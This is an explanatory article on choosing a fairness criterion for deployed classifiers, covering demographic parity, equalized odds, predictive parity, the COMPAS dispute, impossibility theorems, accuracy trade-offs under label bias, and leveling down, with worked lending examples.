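# Choosing a fairness criterion for a deployed classifier

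## What do the fairness criteria require, and why do they conflict?

A classifier is a procedure that sorts people into two sets using what an organisation knows about them. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers to decide whom to interview, and public agencies to decide whose file to investigate. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether classifiers treat groups justly, where a group is a set of people who share a characteristic such as sex, race or nationality. Much of the work in this field involves fairness criteria, which are numerical conditions that compare a classifier's decisions or mistakes between groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, by Berk, Heidari and colleagues, distinguishes at least six kinds of fairness for criminal justice alone. Several of the common criteria contradict one another.

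*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict between fairness criteria to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that no test can satisfy them all. The debate resumed in 2016 over a risk score used in American courts. An organisation that wants a fair classifier therefore has to choose among the definitions, and a poor choice can reduce accuracy and even hurt the group that the organisation set out to protect.

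### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers work in two steps. A model first gives each person a score that rises with their estimated chance of the outcome of interest, such as repaying a loan. The organisation then sets a threshold and selects everyone who scores above it. A lower threshold lets in more people who would repay and also more who would default.

Take a lender with 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. Sixty of A's applicants would repay a loan, and 30 of B's would. The share of a group that truly has the outcome is its base rate, so the base rates here are 60% and 30%. The lender's classifier is imperfect, and equally so for both groups. It selects 80% of the people who would repay (the true positive rate, or TPR) and 20% of the people who would default (the false positive rate, or FPR). Sorting the applicants by decision and by outcome gives each group's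 confusion matrix:

| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 48 true positives | 8 false positives | 24 true positives | 14 false positives |
| Refused | 12 false negatives | 32 true negatives | 6 false negatives | 56 true negatives |

"Positive" means that a person has the outcome, or that the classifier predicts it, whether or not the outcome is desirable. In lending, a positive prediction brings a benefit. In a bail hearing, it may lead to detention, and a false positive is then someone in jail who would not have offended. The formulas are the same in every setting, but the stakes in each cell of the confusion matrix vary.

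### The criteria

Except for worst-group error, each of the usual criteria for decisions requires some quantity computed from the confusion matrix to be equal in every group. In the formulas below, TP, FP, TN and FN are a group's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and N is the group's size.

| Criterion | Quantity | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
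| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | 56% | 38% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and also false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN), and FP / (FP + TN) | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Equal error rate | Share of wrong decisions | (FP + FN) / N | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive parity | Predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 85.7% | 63.2% |
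| Equal false positive share | False positives in the whole group | FP / N | 8% | 14% |
| Lowest worst-group error | Error rate of the group with the highest | largest (FP + FN) / N | 20% | 20% |

Demographic parity, often called statistical parity, requires the lender to select the same share of each group. It is the only criterion in the table that needs no information about who would repay, which is an advantage because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say that many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because it does not need this information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. First, a lender can satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully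 in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the percentages match. Second, the criterion rules out even a perfect classifier, which in the example would select 60 people from A and 30 from B.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes two criteria that compare people with the same true outcome. Equalized odds requires that these people have the same chance of selection whatever their group, which means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so people who would repay get loans at the same rate in both groups. The lender's classifier meets both criteria.

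The classifier also meets the equal error rate criterion, but only by coincidence. A group's error rate is a weighted sum of its two kinds of mistake, p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate. A and B have different weights, and the sums agree only because the lender misses 20% of those who would repay and wrongly accepts 20% of those who would default. If the classifier caught 90% of repayers in both groups with the same false positive rate, it would still satisfy equalized odds, but the error rates would be 14% in A and 17% in B.

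Predictive parity requires that, among the people the lender selects, the same share repay in each group. Here 48 of A's 56 borrowers repay but only 24 of B's 38, so lending to a member of B is much riskier for the bank than lending to a member of A.

Calibration applies the same idea to the score itself, at every value rather than only above the threshold. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the score to equal that chance, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. For example, a calibrated score might have two values above the threshold, 0.9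 and 0.6. If 40 selected members of one group score 0.9 and 10 score 0.6, 84% of them will repay. If those numbers are reversed in the other group, 66% will repay, even though each score means the same chance of repayment in both groups.

The false positive share is the number of people wrongly selected divided by the size of the whole group, rather than by the number who lack the outcome. The lender's false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but 70 people in B would default and only 40 in A would, so the lender wrongly selects 14% of B and 8% of A. This difference matters whenever a wrong selection harms the person selected, as when a borrower defaults on a loan.

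Worst-group error is the highest error rate among the groups. Minimax training aims to minimize it, which doesn't require any equality between groups.

Suppose the lender wants demographic parity and raises B's selection rate to 56%. Only 30 people in B would repay, so at least 26 of the 56 loans must go to people who would default. B's error rate therefore rises from 20% to at least 26%, even if the classifier finds everyone who would repay. If the lender instead picks the 18 extra borrowers at random from the applicants it had refused, the expected error rate in B is about 34%. A's error rate stays at 20%, so the groups no longer have equal error rates, and equalized odds no longer holds.

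### Measuring a criterion and imposing one

Measuring a fairness criterion requires only the counts and does not change the classifier. The measured classifier is usually the unconstrained one, which best serves the decision-maker's own objective with no fairness condition. Imposing a criterion means changing the classifier until the criterion holds, exactly or within some tolerance.

Engineers can try to meet a fairness criterion before, during or after training. Before training, they can alter the data, for instance by removing information that would permit discrimination. During training, they can add a penalty that grows with the gap between the groups. Kleinberg and colleagues cite early examples of both. However, altering the data can make fairness measurements misleading. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues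 resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. Traditional measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

After training, the organisation can leave the model alone and change only how it turns scores into decisions. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this with a separate threshold for each group. As a group's threshold moves, its true and false positive rates move together along a curve. Equal opportunity requires a point with the same true positive rate on each curve, which ordinary thresholds can achieve. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. If the score predicts better for one group, that point may lie below the better curve, and the decision-maker then has to choose between two thresholds at random, so chance decides some cases. Group thresholds make a classifier attribute-aware, meaning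 that it uses group membership when it decides, which an attribute-blind classifier may not do.

### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The conflict between the criteria follows from arithmetic on the confusion matrix. A group of N people with base rate p contains pN people who have the outcome and (1 − p)N who do not. The classifier therefore produces TPR × pN true positives and FPR × (1 − p)N false positives. Since PPV is the true positives' share of everyone selected, the ratio (1 − PPV)/PPV is simply false positives over true positives:

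(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR]

Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova published in 2017:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8, and for group B it is 0.429 × 0.583 × 0.8. Both come to 0.20, as they should. The first factor, p/(1 − p), depends on the applicants, so the lender cannot choose it. If it differs between the groups but FPR and TPR do not, the predictive values must differ to compensate.

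Suppose the lender also insists on a predictive value of 85.7% in B and still wants to reach 80% of B's repayers. The identity then gives B a false positive rate of 5.7%, or four people out of 70, compared with 20% in A. This classifier would violate equalized odds, even though it might be excellent for B. Choosing a different common threshold doesn't help either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traced the error rates of a calibrated score across the whole range of thresholds, for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and found a gap at every threshold.

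Under the identity, predictive parity and equalized odds can both hold if the classifier never selects anyone who would default, because FPR is then zero and PPV is 100% in both groups. This is possible even if the lender misses some repayers, but other criteria still fail. A lender that finds 80% of repayers in each group and makes no false positives would select 48% of A and 24% of B, with error rates of 12% and 6%. With unequal base rates, no useful but imperfect classifier meets every criterion in the table.

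Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for a related reason. A group's selection rate equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR), which in the example is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 points. The selection rates match only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and a classifier with TPR equal to FPR is no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues illustrate the lottery with an imaginary bank that screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. In each group, the bank passes 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of the rest. Both criteria hold, but the applicants who pass are no more likely to repay on time than those who don't.

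Some pairs of criteria can be satisfied together. A lender with only 20 loans for each group could, with a good enough score, give 18 of them to repayers in each. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 20% and a predictive value of 90%. But this would violate equal opportunity, since those 18 people are 30% of A's repayers and 60% of B's.

### The COMPAS dispute and the two theorems

The identity became important because of a public dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their new arrests over two years, and treated every score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black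 defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored above 4. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scored 4 or lower. ProPublica concluded that the tool's errors were unequal by race.

Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and by ProPublica's own counts it nearly did: 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that with base rates this far apart, a tool with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates. Moving the cut-off from 4 to 7, as some critics wanted, still left a large imbalance in error rates.

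In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. By the identity, that ratio is roughly the product of three factors: 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate among black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher predictive value. So the base rates account for much of the disparity but not all of it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important error in the two-year datasets, which could change the sizes of these factors but not the identity itself. New arrests are also an imperfect record of new crimes. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the recorded base rates carry label bias, meaning that the recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group.

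Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel theorem for scores. The score must be calibrated within each group, the average score for people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and the average score for people who lack the outcome must also be the same in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect.

The proof is short enough to run on the lender's applicants. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome, so A's scores total 60 and B's total 30. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters, each the same in both groups as the conditions require. Then:

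Group A: 60y + 40x = 60

Group B: 30y + 70x = 30

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. Every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same line, with many solutions. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to scores from a loan officer as much as to scores from a computer.

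*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the common labels "separation" for equalized odds and "sufficiency" for calibration. Matsui Smola and Smola add "independence", which extends demographic parity from a single decision to the whole distribution of scores. They prove that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three. This is stricter than the result for single decisions, where the lender with 20 loans per group could achieve both equal selection and equal predictive value.

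### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern exact equality, which few organisations need. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted violations shrink towards zero. But this result gives little indication of how far the data can be from either condition when the tolerance is, say, five percentage points.

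The gaps between groups on these criteria can be small even when their base rates differ widely. Suppose the lender had a more accurate score and a stricter threshold, and selected 38 people from A, of whom 36 would repay, and 20 from B, of whom 18 would repay. The true positive rate would be 60% in both groups. The false positive rates would be 5% in A and 2.9% in B, and the predictive values would be 94.7% and 90%. Each gap is under five points, although the base rates are 30 points apart.

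In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that two groups could have while staying within a given tolerance of each other. With a five-point tolerance, they found many feasible combinations wherever the base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then checked real datasets for a list of selected people that met the tolerances without any loss of predictive value. For employment in New York, lists of any length worked, whether the groups were sexes or races. For a German exam in Ukraine, where 27% of rural and 9% of urban pupils had the outcome, no list worked. No list worked for another Ukrainian exam either, even though the base rates for the sexes differed by only 6.4 points.

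These results show only that such lists exist. The search used the true outcomes to find them, and a model that has to predict those outcomes may not be able to identify the same people. Still, the results show that the impossibility theorems are a poor reason to give up before looking at the data.

The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds leaves less room for compromise. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates is at least the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR). For the lender, this lower bound is 18 points, exactly the gap in selection rates that its classifier already has. If the lender closes that gap by selecting more of B and leaving A unchanged, the two groups' true or false positive rates must differ by at least 18 points. The bound falls only if the base rates converge or the classifier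 becomes less informative.

Yet a real classifier's gaps may be well above any such floor, and then several can shrink together. Suppose the lender had started with poor data on B, accepting only 60% of B's repayers and 30% of its defaulters. Better data that raised the first rate to 80% and lowered the second to 20% would close the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and overall error. The gap in predictive value would fall from 39.5 to 22.5 points, and only the gap in selection rates would grow, from 17 to 18 points. Adjustment after training can have a similar effect. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) built a method that searches for the best joint compromise between demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. In their experiments, it improved fairness across the definitions at once with little loss of performance.

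A single reported metric is weak evidence of fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* warns that studies reporting only one metric can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see. Reporting more metrics helps, but *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that whenever the data of two groups differ, a classifier can pass any finite list of criteria and still fail another, even if the base rates are equal. Which gaps matter for a given decision depends on the people it affects, and the theorems do not settle that question.

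## When does a fairness constraint lower accuracy, and when does it raise it?

If an organisation's records of past outcomes are correct, and its unconstrained classifier makes as few mistakes as possible, a fairness constraint can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. If the records are wrong more often for one group, a constraint can raise accuracy, but it can also add mistakes and create a new inequality.

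### The best rule, and the price of leaving it

Suppose a lender knows the probability q that an applicant will repay. Let a wrong acceptance cost c and a wrong refusal cost 1 − c. Accepting then has an expected cost of c(1 − q), and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Accepting is cheaper when q is greater than c, so the best rule is to accept every applicant whose q is above the cut-off c. If both mistakes cost the same, the cut-off is 50% and the rule maximises accuracy. A bank that earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default should use a cut-off of 80%.

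A constraint changes this calculation because each acceptance now also affects the gap between the groups. Suppose group A has the higher rate. Accepting another member of A widens the gap, and accepting another member of B narrows it. Let λ be the price that the lender puts on the gap, just high enough to bring the gap within the permitted tolerance. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, set out the best rules under this kind of constraint. For an attribute-aware lender they come to:

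| Constraint | Accept from A if | Accept from B if |
|---|---|---|
| None | q > c | q > c |
| Demographic parity | q > c + λ/a | q > c − λ/b |
| Equal opportunity | q > c / (1 − λ/a₁) | q > c / (1 + λ/b₁) |

In these formulas, a and b are the groups' shares of all applicants, and a₁ and b₁ are the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and would repay. Demographic parity shifts each group's cut-off by a fixed amount, because every acceptance counts equally towards the selection rate. Equal opportunity multiplies the cut-off by a factor, because only repayers count towards the true positive rate, so an acceptance counts in proportion to q, the applicant's probability of repaying. With 100 applicants in each group, base rates of 60% for A and 30% for B, and c at 50%, a Lagrange multiplier of 0.05 gives cut-offs of 60% for A and 40% for B under demographic parity, and 60% and 37.5%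 under equal opportunity.

Everyone between the old cut-off and the new one now gets the decision with the worse expected outcome, so the constraint cannot improve on the best rule. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, refusing a person who has a 60% chance of repaying raises the chance of a mistake from 40% to 60%. Small shifts add few mistakes, because people near the old cut-off are almost as likely to default as to repay. If 100 applicants are spread evenly over all probabilities, moving the cut-off from 50% to 60% changes ten decisions and adds one expected mistake. Moving it from 50% to 70% changes 20 decisions and adds four.

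The lender from the previous section shows how much the choice of criterion matters. Suppose its score has only two values, and it accepts the high scorers. Among high scorers, 86% in A and 63% in B would repay, and among low scorers, 27% and 10% would. Accepting the high scorers is therefore the best rule at a 50% cut-off, and its accuracy is 80%. Requiring equal opportunity doesn't lower accuracy, because the classifier already satisfies it. Requiring demographic parity lowers accuracy to 73.6% at best, which the lender reaches by accepting B's 38 high scorers and only 38 of A's 56, chosen by lottery. In the formula, this raises A's cut-off by 36 points to 86% and lowers B's by the same amount to 14%.

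The guarantee covers only what the unconstrained classifier maximises, which need not be accuracy. If the bank with the 80% cut-off has to lower it to 70% for one group, it will make more correct decisions but earn less money. The guarantee also compares the constrained rule only with the best possible rule that uses the same information. A deployed model may fall well short of that rule, so retraining it with a constraint may improve both fairness and accuracy.

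### How large the loss is in practice

Many measurements of how much fairness constraints lower accuracy mix two effects, because a constraint often changes both how many people a classifier selects and which people. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) separated these effects by holding the number selected fixed, as a scholarship fund or a clinic with limited places has to. It then measured how far predictive value fell on six datasets when group-specific thresholds were used to meet a fairness criterion. Averaged over all selection rates from 1% to 100%, demographic parity lowered predictive value by 0.1 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The loss was 2.5 to 2.8 points on three of the six, including the COMPAS data and the Adult data on incomes. Equal opportunity lowered predictive value by at most 1.4 points on any of the six.

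These averages somewhat understate the loss from the constraints, because there is none when a classifier selects everyone. The loss was highest at low selection rates on four of the datasets, at medium rates on one, and at high rates on another. An organisation should therefore measure the loss at the selection rate it will use.

Goethals and colleagues also altered the Adult data one property at a time to see what determines how much accuracy is lost. Narrowing the gap in base rates reduced the loss, and so did shrinking the disadvantaged group, because fewer decisions then had to change. Adding random noise to everyone's data also reduced it, since a poor model has less accuracy to lose. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's data increased it, especially for equal opportunity. That criterion usually lowers accuracy the less of the two, but if one group's data are so bad that the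 classifier misses many of its qualified people, the classifier has to miss the same share in the other group.

In 2021 Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in machine learning for public policy. One explanation is that public agencies often have places for only a few of the people who need them. If an agency can help 20 people and each group has hundreds in need, a good model can fill all 20 places correctly from either group, so moving places between groups barely lowers accuracy. In tests by Goethals and colleagues, the loss of accuracy at very low selection rates was negligible only if the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model was good enough. The 2021 result is therefore a poor guide for an agency that looks for something rare, such as fraud, or has a weak model.

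Austria's employment service had a weak model, known as AMAS, that predicted which job seekers would soon find work so that caseworkers could direct support to the others. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from its published coefficients and applied it to data on 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna, using 30% of them as the test set. They compared it with an ordinary logistic regression and with several methods for reducing the gaps between women and men. In the table, a selected person is someone the model expects to find work, so a false positive is someone who needed support and would have missed it.

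| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Selection rate, women minus men | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AMAS model | 67% | 7% | 19 points | 19 points |
| Plain regression | 69% | 13% | 30 points | 23 points |
| Regression on reweighted data | 66% | 11% | 10 points | 9 points |
| Regression on data stripped of gender information | 64% | 19% | 9 points | 6 points |
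| Regression trained with a fairness constraint | 66% | 13% | 12 points | 0 points |
| AMAS adjusted for equalized odds | 64% | 11% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Plain regression adjusted for equalized odds | 65% | 17% | 3 points | 3 points |

Every adjusted model was three to five percentage points less accurate than the plain regression and one to three points less accurate than the original. The abstract's claim that most of the methods improved fairness without compromising performance is therefore stronger than the results support. But the test set had about 200 people, so a three-point difference is six people, and the true loss of accuracy could be larger or close to zero.

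Accuracy is also a poor measure of this system. The reported error rates imply that about 32% of the test group found work, so predicting that nobody would find work would be right about 68% of the time, as often as the original model. The false positive rate is more informative. Adjusting the original model for equalized odds nearly closed the gap between women and men, but it raised the false positive rate from 7% to 11%, so more people who needed help would have missed it.

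Losses were larger on the American COMPAS data. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) trained a series of models on these data and compared the most accurate one with the one closest to demographic parity. The second model's accuracy was 30.93% lower for Black defendants and 4.51% lower for everyone else. They then checked both models against records of who reoffended within two years. Total mistakes rose from 170 to 252 for Black defendants and from 151 to 172 for others. Equalized odds gave similar results.

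The article also describes an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, who used American mortgage applications from 2019. A constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Accuracy fell by about three points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. Total approvals rose by about 11%, so part of this loss came from approving more people rather than different people. The study measured accuracy against the lenders' past decisions, so approving someone a lender had refused counted as a false positive, whether or not that person would have repaid. If those refusals were discriminatory, some of the measured loss in accuracy reflects disagreement with discriminatory decisions.

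### When the records are wrong

Suppose the lender's records wrongly list 10 of B's 30 repayers as defaulters, and that these errors are unrelated to score, so they affect 8 of the 24 high-scoring repayers and 2 of the 6 low-scoring ones. The recorded true positive rate in B is 16 out of 20, still 80%. The recorded false positive rate is 22 out of 80, or 27.5%, although the true rate is 20%. Only 16 of B's 38 high scorers, or 42%, are now recorded as repayers. This is below the 50% cut-off, so an unconstrained classifier trained on these records will reject everyone in B.

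For each constraint, the next table shows the most accurate rule the lender could learn from the flawed records and how that rule would really perform. Where a constraint requires a lottery, the numbers are expected values.

| Constraint | Accepted from A, B | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy | True positive rate, A and B | True false positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56, 0 | 80% | 75% | 80%, 0% | 20%, 0% |
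| Equal opportunity | 56, 38 | 77% | 80% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| Equalized odds | 59, 38 | 75.5% | 78.5% | 80%, 80% | 27.5%, 20% |
| Demographic parity | 38, 38 | 70.6% | 73.6% | 54%, 80% | 14%, 20% |

The equal opportunity constraint restores the best rule exactly. A lender that trusted its records would believe that the constraint had lowered accuracy by three points, when it had raised accuracy by five.

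Equalized odds does worse. The lender's original classifier had equal error rates in both groups, but in the records its false positive rate is 20% in A and 27.5% in B. To remove a gap that exists only in the records, the lender has to move A's decisions away from the best rule. It refuses 2.5% of A's high scorers at random and accepts 10% of its low scorers, which lets in three more people who will default and makes the true error rates unequal. Even so, the constrained classifier is more accurate than the unconstrained one learned from the same records, because the unconstrained one rejects everyone in B.

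In 2020 Blum and Stangl studied errors of this kind, in which the records mark qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. They showed that imposing equal opportunity can make a classifier trained on such biased data more accurate. As the lender's case shows, this recovery requires that the best rule satisfy equal opportunity, since otherwise the constraint would rule it out. The errors also have to be random with respect to score. If the records had instead missed all six of B's low-scoring repayers and four of the high-scoring ones, the recorded true positive rate in B would be 100%, and equal opportunity would require an unnecessary correction.

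Recovery also depends on the size of the group with good records. Suppose A had only 10 applicants, in the same proportions as before. Compared with refusing everybody, accepting high scorers would remove four recorded mistakes in A but add six in B. The lender would therefore make fewer recorded mistakes by refusing everybody, which also satisfies equal opportunity because both true positive rates are zero. Refusing everybody would have a true accuracy of 67%, compared with 71% for the unconstrained classifier.

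Liao and Naghizadeh, in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out in general which criteria survive which errors. In their model, a firm learns its thresholds from flawed data, with or without a constraint, and then applies them to people whose true qualifications may differ from the records. A criterion survives if it still holds for those true qualifications. The answer depends on which numbers the error distorts:

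| Error in the data | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records mark some qualified members of the disadvantaged group as unqualified | Survive | Survive | Fail |
| Records mark some unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified | Survive | Usually fail | Survive |
| Scores are too low for qualified members of the disadvantaged group | Fail | Fail | Survive |

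Random errors in the records of qualified people leave the scores of the remaining recorded repayers looking just as they did, so the measured true positive rate stays correct at every threshold. The same errors add qualified people to the recorded defaulters, which distorts the false positive rate. Selection rates do not depend on outcomes at all, so no labelling error can disturb them. Equalized odds needs both of the other rates to be right, and each of these errors distorts at least one of them. If the scores are wrong for qualified and unqualified people alike, none of the criteria generally survives. (Scores that are too low can also change how the decisions affect people later on, which is a separate question from accuracy.)

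A constraint that survives biased data can still lead to bad decisions. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that when the records understate B's qualifications, the thresholds under demographic parity or equal opportunity rise or stay the same in both groups. When they rise, the firm turns away qualified people from A as well as B, because the constraint ties A's threshold to B's. The lender avoided this only because its score has two values, so a small shift was impossible. The tie gives a firm another reason to correct its data. Without the constraint, errors about B affect only decisions about B, and the firm has little incentive to fix them if B is small.

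Liao and Naghizadeh tested the theory on FICO credit scores, using repayment rates for each race. They treated these rates as the truth, lowered them for Black borrowers by up to half, learned thresholds from the altered rates, and applied those thresholds to the original rates. Even at fairly low levels of bias, the unconstrained rule excluded all Black borrowers, and every constraint prevented this. Demographic parity and equal opportunity still held. When the firm tried to equalise false positive rates, the true gap in those rates grew from less than one point to about four.

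The firm's earnings fell as the bias grew under demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, mostly because the thresholds rose for white borrowers, who were the majority. Under equal false positive rates, earnings could rise as the bias grew. At high levels of bias they could exceed what the firm earned under the unconstrained rule, even though the constraint failed to deliver the equality it was supposed to guarantee.

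Liao and Naghizadeh repeated the test on two standard datasets, Adult and German credit records. They marked up to half of the qualified women in Adult, and of the qualified people under 30 in the German data, as unqualified. In a separate run, they marked unqualified men, or people over 30, as qualified. The criteria mostly held up or failed as the theory predicted. The one exception was equal opportunity in the German data, which held up when it was predicted to fail, partly because those data contain few unqualified people over 30 to mislabel. Equalized odds had looked fairly robust on the FICO scores but did not hold up in general on these datasets. Some constrained classifiers were also more accurate than the unconstrained one, and Liao and Naghizadeh suggest that the constraint stops a model from fitting the errors in its training data too closely.

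In all these experiments, the researchers introduced the errors themselves, so they knew what they were. An organisation has to guess what errors its data contain, and a wrong guess can reverse the advice about which criterion to use. Equal opportunity was less sensitive than demographic parity to mislabelled repayers, but in a further simulation it was more sensitive to understated scores.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

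Some legal scholars reject the idea of a general trade-off. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) argues that a classifier's accuracy is always measured against a recorded proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know. An employer wants to know who will do the job well but has data only on whom it hired in the past. If past hiring was biased, a constraint that lowers agreement with those records may improve the choice of employees. By this argument, a fairness constraint must lower accuracy only if three conditions hold: the fairness criterion does not incorporate accuracy, the recorded outcome closely tracks the real one, and the recorded outcome is unbiased.

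The lender example confirms the core of this argument, since equal opportunity reduced accuracy measured against the flawed records but raised true accuracy. But label bias does not guarantee that a constraint will raise true accuracy. All three constraints in the example faced the same bias, and demographic parity still left the lender with lower true accuracy than no constraint. Cofone concedes in a footnote that a constraint could correct too little or too much, depending on the size of the bias and of the adjustment. This is the main practical problem, because an organisation that does not know how biased its records are cannot know which constraint will overcorrect.

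The first of the three conditions is mistaken. Equalized odds and predictive parity require error rates to be equal across groups, not low, so even a lottery satisfies equalized odds. Even with perfect records, a lender whose best rule finds 80% of repayers in one group and 60% in the other has to move its cut-offs to satisfy equal opportunity, and every move adds mistakes. The second condition is too strong. If the only flaw in the recorded outcome is noise that affects everyone equally, shifting the cut-offs lowers accuracy less than it appears to, but still lowers it as long as the score carries information about the real outcome.

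For most prediction problems, an organisation could train several models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. An organisation that has deployed one of these models may therefore be able to find a fairer one without losing accuracy. In the Austrian results, regression on reweighted data was almost as accurate as the model the employment service had built, with half the gap in selection rates. But the most accurate model of all, the plain regression, had the widest gap.

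The argument about flawed targets is most persuasive in criminal justice, where arrests stand in for crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. They also found that a model can magnify such a bias. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be classed as high risk in the COMPAS data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a model trained on that data. The lender's cut-off similarly excluded all of group B, although only a third of the group's repayment records were wrong.

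From this they conclude that a constraint on such a model should not reduce its accuracy about actual reoffending. Their data cannot establish that, because nobody has records of undetected crimes, but we can use their counts to calculate how large the bias would have to be. Among Black defendants, the model closest to demographic parity reduced the number wrongly classed as high risk from 63 to 2. It raised the number classed as low risk who had reoffended according to the records from 107 to 250. (The article uses "false positive" in two senses, and this reading follows its explanation of the counts.) Judged by the records, the model avoided 61 mistakes and made 143 new ones. For its true accuracy to be no worse, at least 41 of those 143 people, or 29%, would have to be innocent of the kind of crime the court is trying to prevent. Any undetected offenders among the other 61 people would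 raise that figure.

That requirement is hard to meet if the court cares about all crime, but easier if it cares only about violent crime, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say it should, because many rearrests are for minor offences. But then the records overstate the danger from defendants of every race, and a fairness constraint is an indirect remedy. The court would do better to use a model that predicts violent offences, or to raise the threshold for everyone, and then check how much of the gap between the groups remains.

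## Can a constraint leave every group worse off?

A fairness constraint can leave every group worse off. It restricts only the gap between groups, so an organisation can satisfy it by treating the better-served group worse. Leveling down means reaching equality by making one or more groups worse off while no group gains. It can happen at the moment of decision, which in lending is before anyone has repaid a loan or defaulted. Every group can lose if the classifier may not use group membership, or if engineers build the constraint into the training of a complex model.

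The lender from the earlier sections levels down when it adopts demographic parity, because its most accurate option is to cut A's loans from 56 to 38 to match B's. Eighteen people in A lose their loans, about 15 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in B gains one. The lender could instead accept 18 more people from B, but about 16 of them would default, and accuracy would be 72.7% rather than 73.6%.

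The loss is easier to see in medicine. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can flag more Black patients, but this causes more false alarms. Suppose this raises the share of cancers it catches among Black patients from 70% to 80%, and any more false alarms would be unacceptable. If the model catches 90% among white patients, the hospital can reach equal opportunity only by missing another ten of every hundred cancers in white patients, which doesn't help any Black patients.

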